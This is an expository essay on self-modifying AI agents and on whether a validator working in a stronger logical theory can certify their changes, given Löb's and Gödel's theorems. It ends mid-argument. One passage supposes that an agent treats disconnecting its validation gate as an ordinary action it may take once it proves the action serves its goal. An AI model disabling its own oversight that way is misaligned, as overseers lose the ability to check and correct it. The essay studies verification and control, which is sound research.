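# Can a validator reasoning in a stronger theory certify an agent's changes to itself?

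## What one theory can prove about another

A self-modifying agent is a program that can rewrite its own decision rules or build a successor to take over its work. Anyone who relies on the first version will want later ones to be just as reliable. One strict way to arrange this is to require the agent to prove mathematically that a change is acceptable before the change takes effect. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that a property "tiles" when agents maintain it over time. They note that past work on the question dealt with such proof-producing agents and met serious obstacles in Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

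Löb's theorem and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem together imply that such an agent cannot prove its own reasoning sound, so it cannot approve a successor that reasons the same way. A natural response is to have a validator, a reasoner outside the agent with stronger axioms, examine each proposed change and decide whether to approve it. Whether this helps depends on what one set of axioms can prove about another.

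### Theories and coded proofs

A theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything provable from them. Every theory discussed here includes basic arithmetic and enough induction for the theorems below to hold. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover zero, the step from one number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is much stronger, and most of mathematics can be proved in it. Let T be the agent theory, in which the agent proves things before it acts, and V the theory in which the validator works.

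Gödel showed that arithmetic can describe proofs by giving a code number to every formula and every finite sequence of formulas. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a program can check whether a given sequence is a proof. The relation "the number n codes a T-proof of the sentence with code m" is therefore computable, like "n is divisible by m", and T can prove or refute each instance by calculation. The provability predicate of T is the formula "some number codes a T-proof of the sentence with code x", and □A denotes this predicate applied to the code of a sentence A.

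It is easy to confuse "T proves A" with □A. The first is a fact about T. The second is a sentence of arithmetic, which T itself may or may not prove. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* give three conditions that connect them, named after Hilbert, Bernays and Löb:

- P1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- P2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- P3: T proves □A → □□A.

P1 holds because an actual proof of A has a code number, and T can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof. P2 expresses the fact that a proof of A → B, followed by a proof of A and then the line B, is a proof of B. P3 comes from carrying out the argument for P1 inside T, which takes about a dozen tedious pages when T is PA. None of the three conditions allows an inference from □A to A.

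### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

One might expect a decent theory to prove □A → A for every sentence A, since this only expresses that whatever the theory proves is so. Löb's theorem is that T proves □A → A only when T already proves A. Martin Löb published it in 1955 in answer to Leon Henkin, who had asked three years earlier whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability must be provable. (By Löb's theorem, it must.)

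The proof also needs the diagonal lemma: for any formula F(x), there is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to F applied to S's code. Suppose T proves □A → A. The lemma gives a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → A). Each of the following lines is then a theorem of T.

1. S → (□S → A), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(S → (□S → A)), from line 1 by P1.
3. □S → □(□S → A), from line 2 by P2.
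4. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 3 by P2 again.
5. □S → □□S, by P3.
6. □S → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □A → A, the assumption.
8. □S → A, from lines 6 and 7.
9. S, from line 8 and the other half of the equivalence.
10. □S, from line 9 by P1.
11. A, from lines 8 and 10.

The argument has the same structure as Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that he does. Löb replaced truth with provability, which turns the paradox into a valid proof. The proof of A uses the assumption only once, at line 7. The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves A also proves any conditional ending in A. So T can prove "if T proves A, then A" exactly when T proves A.

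Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let Con(T) be the arithmetical sentence that no number codes a T-proof of 0 = 1, written ¬□(0 = 1). Since T refutes 0 = 1, Con(T) is equivalent in T to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which is the formula □A → A from Löb's theorem with 0 = 1 as A. If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T).

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, remark that it is in effect Gödel's theorem applied to PA with ¬A added. Suppose PA proves □A → A. Then PA with ¬A added proves ¬□A, the statement that PA does not prove A. If PA does not prove A, adding ¬A to it yields no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, and so PA proves A.

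In *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, Kurahashi (2025) treats the second incompleteness theorem as a collection of theorems, because Gödel, Hilbert and Bernays, and Löb formulated consistency differently, and the unprovability of each formulation depends on different conditions on the provability predicate. Löb's formulation states that 0 = 1 is not provable. For the ordinary predicate, which is built from a plain listing of the axioms and satisfies P1 to P3, the formulations are equivalent.

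As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out, the second incompleteness theorem concerns provability in a particular formal system T, and it doesn't rule out a proof of T's consistency, Con(T), in a different system. For example, ZFC proves Con(PA). A proof of Con(T) inside T would have been poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one asserting its own consistency. The theorem matters more for pairs of theories. If PA proved Con(ZFC), then ZFC would prove it too, because ZFC proves everything PA proves, and ZFC would therefore be inconsistent. So a theory may be able to prove the consistency of a smaller theory, but it can never prove the consistency of a consistent theory that contains it.

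### Three kinds of claim about a program

How useful a proof is to an agent depends on the form of the claim it proves. The relation "this program, on this input, has halted after t steps" is decidable, because one can run the program for t steps and check. Putting "for every" and "there is" in front of decidable conditions like this one gives more complicated claims.

A Π1 claim is a claim that every number has a particular checkable property. "The program never deletes its log" is an example, since it means that for every number t, the program does not delete its log at step t. A single deletion would refute the claim, but no finite number of steps without a deletion would prove it. Con(T), the claim that T is consistent, is also Π1.

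A Σ1 claim is a claim that some number has a checkable property, as in "the program eventually halts". A long enough run will confirm the claim if it is true, but an observer may wait forever without learning that it is false. Every sentence □A is a Σ1 claim, because it means that some number codes a proof of A.

A Π2 claim is that for every input some checkable event eventually happens. "The program answers every request it receives" is one, provided that there is no deadline for the answer. A finite run can neither confirm this nor refute it: there is always another request to try, and an unanswered request may still get its answer later. (With a deadline of, say, a thousand steps, it would be a Π1 claim.)

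### Soundness and reflection

A theory is sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Soundness implies consistency, but not conversely. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so adding ¬Con(PA) as an axiom gives a consistent theory with a false axiom. This theory proves that a program that searches through all PA-proofs and halts when it finds one of 0 = 1 will eventually halt, when in fact it runs forever. An agent reasoning in this theory would be wrong about what some programs do, even though it would never contradict itself.

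Logicians use reflection principles to express soundness inside arithmetic. Local reflection for T consists of a separate sentence □A → A for each arithmetic sentence A, where □A means that T proves A. The instance for 0 = 1 amounts to Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) concludes from Gödel's theorem that a consistent theory cannot prove even the weakest instances of its own reflection. According to *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), a weak theory of arithmetic already proves that Con(T) is equivalent to reflection restricted to simple formulas, roughly the Π1 claims.

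Uniform reflection, RFN(T), allows a free variable. For each formula φ(x) it contains the sentence

for every x: if T proves φ(x), then φ(x),

where the φ(x) inside "T proves" stands for the sentence obtained by writing in the numeral for the particular number x. Local reflection is the special case in which φ has no variable.

Approving a successor requires uniform reflection. Number the possible actions and let φ(x) mean "action x is acceptable". Suppose that the successor takes an action only after proving in T that the action is acceptable. Whoever approves this successor must show that every action it may take is acceptable, which requires the displayed sentence with this φ. Local reflection would supply only a separate sentence for each action. Ten such sentences would be enough for ten possible actions, but if the number of actions is unbounded, they are not enough in general, because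 a finite proof can use only finitely many of them. The inference from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), ... to "φ(x) for every x" is called the ω-rule. It has infinitely many premises, so a finite proof cannot use it. *Reducing $\omega$-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) cites the logician Ulf Schmerl's view that uniform reflection is a formalized analogue of the ω-rule.

Both principles are infinite lists of sentences, one for each A or φ. The obvious way to write "everything T proves is true" as a single axiom needs an arithmetical formula that works as a truth predicate, and Löb's theorem rules that out. Suppose T proved W(A) ↔ A for every sentence A, where W(A) is short for a formula W applied to A's code. Then W would satisfy P1 to P3, and T would prove W(A) → A for every A, so by Löb's theorem T would prove every A. In arithmetic, we therefore have to use the list. Little is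 lost, since the sentences on the list are all true exactly when T is sound.

### From T to T+1

T+1 is the theory whose axioms are those of T together with every sentence in RFN(T). If T is sound, the new axioms are true, so T+1 is also sound. T+1 proves Con(T), and for each formula φ it proves that every T-provable instance of φ holds. Gödel's theorem also applies to T+1, so if T+1 is consistent, it does not prove Con(T+1), let alone all of RFN(T+1). Adding RFN(T+1) to T+1 gives T+2, and logicians have continued this process past all the finite stages. Some add only the consistency sentence at each stage, which is how *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) describes Turing's programme.

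T+1 is stronger than T, but logicians use "stronger" in two senses, and a validator that is stronger in one need not be stronger in the other. In the plain sense, a theory is stronger than another if it proves everything the other proves and more. The second sense is consistency strength. Walsh defines S as at least as strong as T in this sense if a suitable base theory, usually a weak one, proves that Con(S) implies Con(T). If the implication is provable in both directions, S and T are equiconsistent. For example, ZFC is equiconsistent both with ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis and with ZFC plus its negation, though these two extensions contradict each other. The continuum hypothesis states that no set of real numbers is intermediate in size between the whole numbers and all the reals.

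If T is consistent, T+1 is stronger than T in the plain sense, and if T+1 is also consistent, it has higher consistency strength too. If the base theory proved that Con(T) implies Con(T+1), then T+1, which includes the base theory and proves Con(T), would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

PA with ¬Con(PA) added is stronger than PA in the sense that it proves more, but the two theories are equiconsistent. The proof of Gödel's second theorem is elementary enough to go through in the base theory, which therefore proves that if PA is consistent, so is PA with ¬Con(PA). PA+1 has higher consistency strength than PA with ¬Con(PA), but does not contain it, because PA+1 refutes the added axiom. This is not limited to artificial examples. Walsh observes that many of the extensions of set theory that mathematicians seriously study are jointly inconsistent but still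 comparable in consistency strength. So knowing only that its validator reasons in a "stronger" theory does not tell an agent whether the validator accepts the agent's axioms, or whether it can prove even one instance of reflection for them.

Set theorists usually mean something else by "reflection principle". In a typical version of theirs, any given statement true of the whole universe of sets is also true within some set-sized level of it. Ordinary set theory proves some of these principles, whereas no consistent theory proves its own RFN.

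Suppose an agent reasoning in T wants to change its rules. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the trust it needs as a formal proof that any later agent's conclusions will be true, and calls the inability to form that trust the Löbian obstacle. If the changed agent will also reason in T, the original agent cannot give this proof, because it would have to prove reflection for T. So it asks an outside validator that reasons in V to judge the change. Can the validator approve a change that the agent could not, and why would anyone rely on that approval?

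## The case that a stronger validator can approve an agent's changes

The argument for an outside validator starts from a proof that a parent agent would like to give about its successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this proof for agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn. An ordinary theory can carry out every step of the proof except an appeal to reflection, which a stronger theory can supply.

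### The parent's proof about its successor

The parent has a goal G. It performs an action only after proving that the action will either achieve G or change nothing of consequence. One of its possible actions is to build a successor that reasons in a theory S and follows the same rule, searching for proofs in S and acting only when it finds one. Let Safe(b) abbreviate "if the successor performs b, then b achieves G or nothing of consequence happens". On the supposition that it builds the successor, the parent tries to prove each of these lines:

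1. For every action b, if the successor performs b, then S proves Safe(b).
2. For every action b, if S proves Safe(b), then Safe(b).
3. For every action b, if the successor performs b, then Safe(b), from lines 1 and 2.
4. For every action b, if the successor performs b, then b achieves G or nothing of consequence happens, from line 3 by writing out Safe(b).
5. If the successor performs no action, nothing of consequence happens.
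6. The successor achieves G or nothing of consequence happens, from lines 4 and 5.

Line 6 is what the parent's rule demands before it may build the successor.

The parent gets line 1 by inspecting the successor's code. Suppose only one instruction in the program can move the motors, and the program reaches it only after a proof checker has accepted a proof of Safe(b). Then line 1 is a fact about the program's structure, and the parent can prove it with ordinary program verification. Line 5 comes from the same inspection.

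The parent doesn't have to work out which actions the successor will take or which proofs it will find. This matters if the successor is meant to be more capable than the parent. *New report*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a 2015 paper on the subject, explains that an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The paper calls this the Vingean principle. Because of it, the proof has to cover all actions at once, and line 2 has to be an instance of uniform reflection.

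Line 2 is the step that needs the stronger theory. Line 1 is about which proofs exist, while line 4 is about what happens in the world. Reading the successor's code more closely won't get the parent from line 1 to line 4, because the code determines what the successor proves before it acts, but not whether what it proves is true. If the parent also reasons in S, then by Löb's theorem it can prove line 2 only if it can already prove Safe(b) for every action b without relying on the successor's proofs. If the parent reasons in S+1, line 2 is an axiom, so the parent can complete the derivation.

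Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, restate the argument with an explicit verifier and replace the goal with a comparison to a fallback policy, which could be to do nothing. Their agent also has a suggester, an intelligent component that the designers do not fully trust. After each observation, the suggester may propose an action, together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback action. The verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback action otherwise.

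Now let the suggester propose that the agent rewrite itself into a successor of the same design, with a new suggester, a new fallback policy and a theory S. T has to prove that rewriting is at least as good as the old fallback action. Fallenstein and Soares derive this from three premises:

- The expected utility of rewriting is the average, over the possible next observations, of the utility of what the successor would then do. (A separate term covers the chance that the successor's next step is not a matter of observing and acting at all, for instance because something has interfered with its workings.)
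- Following the new fallback policy after the rewrite would be at least as good as taking the old fallback action now.
- After every observation, the successor's chosen action is at least as good as its own fallback action.

The first two premises concern the environment, and the agent has to get them from its model of the world. The third follows from the code and reflection for S. After any observation, the code either chooses the fallback action or chooses an action that S proves is at least as good as the fallback. If it chooses the fallback, the premise holds trivially. Otherwise, reflection for S implies that what S proved is true, so the chosen action is at least as good as the fallback.

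The comparison also shows why T cannot assume reflection for itself. If S is the same theory as T and T proves the third premise by reflection, then by Löb's theorem T proves that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback action. Fallenstein and Soares remark that the new fallback policy would then be the worst possible policy.

### A validator that does not change

An outside observer who believes that the theorems of T are true will conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares note that they rely on this belief to justify the design, and that they would like the agent to justify its successor by the same argument. The designers are in effect already acting as an outside validator, reasoning in informal mathematics that goes beyond T. The proposal is to replace them with a program and formalize their reasoning as proofs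 in V.

In this arrangement the agent sends every proposed change to a gate, which installs the new version only when the validator has proved line 6 for it in V. The validator takes the parent's place in the derivation, but it builds nothing and is never replaced. If V contains RFN(T), line 2 is available in V for every version that reasons in T, so each new version requires only an inspection of its code for lines 1 and 5.

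With an outside validator, every version of the agent can reason in T while the validator continues to reason in V. Without one, a parent reasoning in T+1 can build a successor that reasons in T, but that successor cannot build another agent that reasons in T, so each generation has to use a weaker theory than the last. An agent with a validator never has to prove anything about the soundness of T, and only has to submit its proposed changes and abide by the validator's decisions.

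The Gödel machine, designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, gives a second illustration. It is a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved, from axioms it carries, that rewriting is better than not rewriting. Fallenstein and Soares describe it as an agent with a verifier whose fallback policy is to carry on as a machine of the same kind. If the machine's theory T were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could accept any proposal, and by luck it might accept an optimal one. The machine cannot rule this out, because T cannot prove Con(T), so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. A validator whose theory proves Con(T) can rule it out, though it still has to show that the rewrite is an improvement.

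So far every version reasons in the same theory. An agent may want to adopt stronger axioms, which would let it prove more actions acceptable. Suppose it starts in Peano arithmetic (PA) and wants to move to PA+1, later to PA+2, and so on without end. One fixed validator can approve all these moves. Let PA+ω be the theory whose axioms are all those of PA, PA+1, PA+2 and every later finite stage. A program can list these axioms by working through the stages in turn, so PA+ω is a theory in the sense used here. If PA is sound, each stage is sound, and so is PA+ω.

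For every stage PA+n, the sentences of RFN(PA+n) are axioms of PA+(n+1) and therefore of PA+ω. A validator that reasons in PA+ω can thus prove line 2 for a successor that reasons in any PA+n. Each approval is a finite proof that uses the reflection axioms for one stage.

A consistent validator reasoning in PA+ω can approve each of the agent's changes when the agent asks, but it cannot approve them all in advance. To do that, it would have to prove the single sentence "for every n, PA+n is consistent". Suppose PA+ω proved this sentence. A proof of a contradiction in PA+ω would use only finitely many axioms, so it would already be a proof in some PA+n, and PA+ω can prove this fact about itself. PA+ω would then prove Con(PA+ω), and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

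### The ceiling

No choice of V removes the limit altogether. If V proves Con(S) for a theory S that contains V, then V is inconsistent. Since S contains V, S also proves Con(S) and is therefore inconsistent, as in the earlier case of PA and ZFC. Some number then codes an S-proof of 0 = 1, and V proves this by calculation. V therefore proves both Con(S) and its negation.

A consistent validator therefore cannot certify V itself, or any theory that extends V. If an agent reasons in PA and its validator reasons in PA+ω, the validator can approve the agent's move to any finite stage, but never to PA+ω.

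If V's approval goes through line 2, V can almost always prove that S is consistent, even when it only has to show that the successor's actions are acceptable. For example, suppose V proves that whenever S proves an action to be at least as good as a fallback action, it is. Suppose V also proves that one particular action is worse than the fallback. Then V proves that S does not prove that action to be at least as good as the fallback. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so V has shown that S is consistent. The argument fails only for validators that cannot prove any action to be unacceptable.

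A validator can also be right to refuse a theory that lies below the ceiling. For example, a validator that reasons in PA+1 can prove that PA with ¬Con(PA) added is consistent, but it also disproves the added axiom, so it will rightly not prove reflection for this theory.

An example that Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox suggests that designers should not regret the ceiling. An agent wants a certain button to be pressed eventually and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way, the button gets pressed, so it may as well wait. The same reasoning is available at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.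 The argument needs the agent to accept reflection for its own theory. An agent that reasons in ZFC without such an axiom cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button. A validator that could certify agents reasoning in V would be open to the same mistake, since it could approve waiting now because of an approval it would give later.

The ceiling also limits what V can prove about the agent's whole future. A certificate for one version covers only that version's actions while it is in service. The gate installs whatever V proves acceptable, so to prove that this version and every version the gate will ever install are acceptable, V would have to prove that whatever V proves acceptable is acceptable. That is an instance of reflection for V. An observer who believes that V is sufficiently sound can go through the versions one after another and conclude that all of them are acceptable,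 but V cannot prove this in this form.

### An example from arithmetic

A stronger validator can give approvals that an agent cannot, and one such approval involves the sequences that Reuben Goodstein studied in the 1940s. To get each new term, we write the current term in the current base, with every exponent also in that base, then replace the base everywhere with the next whole number and subtract 1. The base starts at 2, and the sequence stops if it reaches 0. If the first term is 4, we write it as 2², and the second term is 3³ − 1 = 26. In base 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, so the third term is 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41. In base 4, 41 is 2·4² + 2·4 + 1, so the fourth term is 2·5² + 2·5 + 1 − 1 = 60.

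Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it grows for an extremely long time and reaches 0 only after more than 10^121,000,000 steps.

Suppose an agent that reasons in PA is deciding whether to add a routine that takes a number as input, runs that number's Goodstein sequence until it reaches 0, and then returns control to the main program. The agent may install a routine only after proving that the routine always returns control. The statement it must prove is Π2 because it has the form "for every input, there is a step at which the routine halts."

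The claim is true. To see why, replace the base at each stage by ω, the first of the infinite ordinals, which are numbers that continue the counting order beyond the finite ones. The terms 4, 26, 41 and 60 become

ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, ω²·2 + ω·2.

Changing the base from 3 to 4 makes no difference to these expressions, because both bases become ω. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. So the ordinals fall at every step, even while the numbers grow. A falling sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps, so the sequence of numbers must reach 0.

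PA can reproduce this argument for any single input. It has no ordinals, but it can code the ones needed here as ordinary numbers. For the input 4, these ordinals are at most ω^ω. For every input below 16, they stay below the taller tower ω^(ω^ω), and larger inputs may need taller towers still. For each fixed tower, PA proves that every decreasing sequence starting below it ends, and the proof gets longer as the tower gets higher. PA can also prove termination for each input more crudely, because the run is finite and a complete record of it would be a proof that PA could check. For the input 4, that record would be too long for anyone to write down, but the proof with ordinals is of reasonable length.

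Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove that the routine halts on all inputs. From a PA-proof that a program halts on every input, logicians can extract an upper limit on its running time, always from a known family of fast-growing functions. The Goodstein routine's running time eventually exceeds every function in the family, so no such proof exists for it. The separate proofs for 1, 2, 3 and so on use towers of unbounded height, and PA has no single proof that covers all the towers.

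A validator reasoning in PA+1 can finish the argument. Let φ(n) mean "the routine halts on input n".

1. For every n, PA proves φ(n).
2. For every n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n).
3. For every n, φ(n).

Line 1 is a theorem of PA because a uniform recipe turns any n into a PA-proof of φ(n), and PA can verify that the recipe works. Line 2 belongs to RFN(PA), so it is an axiom of PA+1. As in the parent's derivation, the three lines go from a general fact about which proofs exist to a general fact about what happens, and only the middle line goes beyond PA.

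Some validators stronger than PA still cannot prove that the routine halts on every input. If V is PA with Con(PA) added, for example, it has higher consistency strength than PA but does not prove this. Adding any other true Π1 sentence instead is also not enough. A validator for changes of this kind needs reflection for claims that programs halt.

Once the validator approves the routine, the agent can install it and continue to reason in PA, though it still cannot prove the general claim. It could also have managed without the validator by looking for a proof of φ(n) each time an input n arrived and running the routine only after finding one. The search would always succeed, because a proof exists for every n, but the agent could not have proved in advance that it would. The validator's approval lets the agent run the routine on all inputs without this search.

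The permission may have little practical value. The certificate guarantees that control will eventually return, but for the input 4 that will take far longer than any machine will last. If the designers had required an answer within a trillion steps, the routine would have failed on that input, and a validator of any strength would have been right to reject it.

### Whether a fixed outer level is enough

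Participants in online discussions of tiling agents have argued that a system with a fixed outer level would be good enough. One suggested that a parent need only require its successor to act on proofs in T and to build further successors under the same requirement. The agents in the series could then never improve their logic, and the participant asked whether this drawback was too serious.

The suggestion is more attractive for an outside validator than for a parent. Suppose the gate accepts a new version only if its code contains the original proof check, unaltered, in front of every action. A program can test this by comparing text, with no proof search in V. A validator whose theory includes RFN(T) can then show with a single proof that every version the gate will ever accept performs only acceptable actions. This avoids the earlier difficulty about the agent's whole future, because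 the gate no longer installs versions because of V-proofs. The agents may change everything else about themselves, including how they search for proofs and which actions they consider. Agents with a fixed T could still become much more capable, since a better search finds more of the proofs available in T.

A more recent participant, responding to plans for new research on tiling, favoured work that assumes a fixed level in the learning algorithm, provided that the system beneath it can still become very powerful. Desirable properties of such a system might be easier to prove, or at least to support with informal arguments, than those of a system in which everything can change. On this view, the Löbian obstacle matters for a system that rewrites itself without limit until it reaches superintelligence, and less ambitious research does not need to address it.

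Fallenstein and Soares make two predictions that fit this view. They expect that a self-improving system will regularly want to modify itself but leave most of its architecture intact most of the time. They also think it will probably use some form of formal logic whenever it needs very high confidence in a property of a future version's code. MIRI is more cautious about applying the model to real agents. It thinks they are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, though it regards agents that do as the best formal model then available of abstract reasoning about successors.

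Their framework also contains an objection, since it treats the agent as part of the physical world, where outside forces can interfere with its internal operations. A very different architecture might eventually suit the system better, such as one spread over many computers with no single part that acts as the agent. A model that ties the agent to one architecture cannot describe such a change, and a gate that requires the original proof check would reject it.

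The validator and the gate are physical too. The agent treats disconnecting the gate like any other action, and a proof that doing so achieves G would be enough to permit it. The designers would have to include preserving the gate in the definition of an acceptable action, and line 1 would have to cover every way the program can affect the validator's machine.

A related reply to the proposal about learning algorithms was that nobody can tell from the outside whether a learned system contains inner agents with their own plans for self-improvement, so its designers would first have to establish that the level they call fixed will stay fixed. The participant who made the proposal answered that good enough guarantees for the whole system would also imply that its parts are too limited to rewrite it, but thought that people were not yet close to giving such guarantees.

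## The case that a stronger validator only moves the problem

A validator that reasons in V can prove reflection for the agent's theory T, but not for V itself. That would take a third theory, stronger than V, which could not prove reflection for itself either. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* calls this an infinite regress. If that is right, a stronger validator only moves the agent's problem to the validator. There are several arguments for this conclusion, and not all of them apply to a validator that stays fixed.

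### Successors that lose strength

Suppose there is no validator and each parent must certify its own successor. Call T level 0, T+1 level 1, and so on. Level ω has the axioms of all the finite levels, level ω+1 adds uniform reflection for level ω, and the levels continue this way through the larger ordinals. A parent at level α can prove reflection for any level β below α, because its axioms include reflection for β. By Gödel's theorem, it can't prove reflection for its own level or a higher one.

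Each successor therefore has a lower level than its parent. The levels can fall only finitely many times, like the ordinals in Goodstein's sequences, so every line of successors ends. An agent at level 3 can build one at level 2, which can build one at level 1, which can build one at level 0. The agent at level 0 can't certify any agent that reasons in T.

A parent at level ω can have only finitely many generations of descendants, even though there are infinitely many levels below ω. The parent has to build its successor at a particular level, and every level below ω is a finite number n. That successor can have at most n generations of descendants. The parent can choose n to be as large as it likes, but once it has built the successor, no agent in the line can raise that limit.

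Higher starting levels only postpone the choice. A parent at level ω·2 can go down to level ω+k for some finite k. After k more steps the line reaches level ω, and the agent there chooses n, so the line has two free choices instead of one. A first parent at level ω² can decide how many such choices its descendants will have, but the line is still finite. One commentator on tiling agents compared the level to a telomere, the cap on the end of a chromosome, which gets shorter as cells divide.

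Each successor is also weaker than its parent. If T is Peano arithmetic (PA), an agent at level 1 can install the Goodstein routine without help, but its successor at level 0 would have to reject the routine.

The finite length may not matter much in practice. A program can list the axioms of level 10^100 almost as easily as those of level 3, and no real machine will go through 10^100 versions. A more serious problem is that a line of agents like this can only move down the levels, so it can never adopt stronger axioms. Even fixing a typo in the code uses up a level, just as a complete redesign does.

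None of this applies to changes that one fixed validator approves. The levels fall because the agent that receives approval at one step is the agent that gives it at the next. A validator at level ω can approve a successor at level 5, then another at level 5, then one at level 900 and one at level 2, and it can go on like this forever, because giving an approval doesn't use up any of its axioms. (Whether theories chosen in some other way could certify one another without end is a separate question.)

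### The agent and its validator as one system

Another argument applies even if the validator is fixed, because it concerns the agent and validator together. The gate installs a change because V proves that the change is acceptable. V contains T, so every theorem that the agent or the validator acts on is a theorem of V. The pair therefore reasons in V, whatever theory the agent uses for its own proofs, and the theorems of Gödel and Löb apply to V as they do to T.

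Let Acc(c) mean that change c is acceptable. Whoever wants to prove that the pair never installs a bad change needs the sentence

for every change c: if V proves Acc(c), then Acc(c).

This is an instance of reflection for V. If the validator could certify the pair by proving it in V, then by Löb's theorem V would prove Acc(c) for each particular c. The validator would then be useless, because it would approve every change submitted, including one that overwrites the agent with random instructions.

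Two recent papers reach conclusions of this kind. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) finds that a theory T_n can't in general carry out unrestricted self-verification without passing to a substantially stronger theory. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) claims more broadly that the Löbian obstacle forbids full certification of a successor. That is too strong as a general claim, because Löb's theorem stops a system from certifying a successor that reasons in the system's own theory but doesn't stop V from certifying any number of successors that reason in T.

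The argument correctly shows that the pair cannot certify itself, but the validator was only meant to certify new versions of the agent. If V is sound, every approval it gives is correct, whether or not V can prove its own soundness.

A critic can still object that V proves reflection for T only because V has it as an axiom, which won't reassure anyone who doubts that T is sound. The critic is right, and no choice of V would reassure such a person. The validator's job is to inspect the code of each new version, while the designers assume the soundness of T once, when they choose V. So the problem moves from an agent that could never have solved it to people who may or may not have good reasons to believe V's axioms.

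### Repairing or upgrading the validator

That reply depends on V staying as it is. Designers may have to change a validator to fix a bug or replace worn-out hardware, and they may also want it to approve more changes. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, provided that the policy allows compliant cases of unlimited complexity. A case's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The conclusion can't hold for a policy that a computer can check case by case, because each compliant case can then be proved by calculation, even in a weak theory. It does hold for some other policies, such as the requirement that a program never perform a certain action. Under these policies, any sound V will fail to approve some acceptable changes.

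Suppose a validator at level ω has a slow proof search, and a programmer writes a faster validator that also approves a change only after finding a proof in V that the change is acceptable. The old validator can inspect the new code and prove that the new validator will approve only changes that V proves acceptable. The old validator can't prove that those changes will be acceptable, because that is reflection for V again. The proof it can give may well satisfy someone who already trusts V, but it only relates the two validators and doesn't show that the changes they approve are safe.

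The old validator can fully certify a replacement that reasons at some finite level n. That replacement, however, can certify only agents below level n, and its own replacement must be weaker still. The problem of the finite chain therefore recurs with the validators.

If the agent wants to adopt the axioms of level ω, it needs a validator at level ω+1 or higher, which the old validator can't certify. The designers then have to use reasoning that goes beyond V to decide whether to accept the new axioms, just as they did when they chose V. If they instead let the validator rule on its own upgrades, the agent and validator together form a self-modifying agent that reasons in V, and the Löbian obstacle applies to it just as it did to the original agent.

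Designers can make such upgrades rare by starting with a much stronger theory than they need. ZFC proves that PA, PA+1, PA+2, PA+ω and many stronger theories are sound. An agent that moves among these theories would never come close to the limit of what a validator reasoning in ZFC can certify. However, the designers then have to rely on the axioms of set theory as well as those of arithmetic. A strong V also doesn't help with bugs or worn-out hardware, and after repairing either, the designers have only the weaker kind of certificate.

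### A tower of supervisors

A June 2026 preprint on the mathematical limits of safety for artificial general intelligence (AGI) contains a theorem about a tower of systems, each supervising the one below. The theorem seems to show that no validator can certify an agent's changes to itself. Its proof relies on an earlier theorem in the preprint about whether safety persists when a program modifies itself.

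In this framework, a program computes a function, which may be undefined for some inputs because the program never returns an output. Safety is a property P of the function, so two programs that compute the same function are either both safe or both unsafe. P must be non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a similar limit for the relation between an agent and a proposed modification.

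Self-modification is a computable rule that turns any program into its next version. The persistence theorem has these hypotheses:

- The rule turns programs that behave alike into programs that behave alike.
- The silent program, which never answers anything, lacks P, and its next version also lacks P.
- At least one program has P and loses it in its next version. The preprint calls a rule that meets this condition and the previous one disruptive.

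A program's status is whether it has P. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule leaves that status unchanged. To prove this, let Q be the property that a program's status is unchanged by the rule. By the first hypothesis, Q depends only on a program's behaviour. Q is also non-trivial, because the silent program has it and the program that loses P does not. Q is therefore undecidable by Rice's theorem.

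This proof is correct. It assumes that the silent program lacks P, but the same proof works if the silent program has P, as it does when P is the property of never deleting its log.

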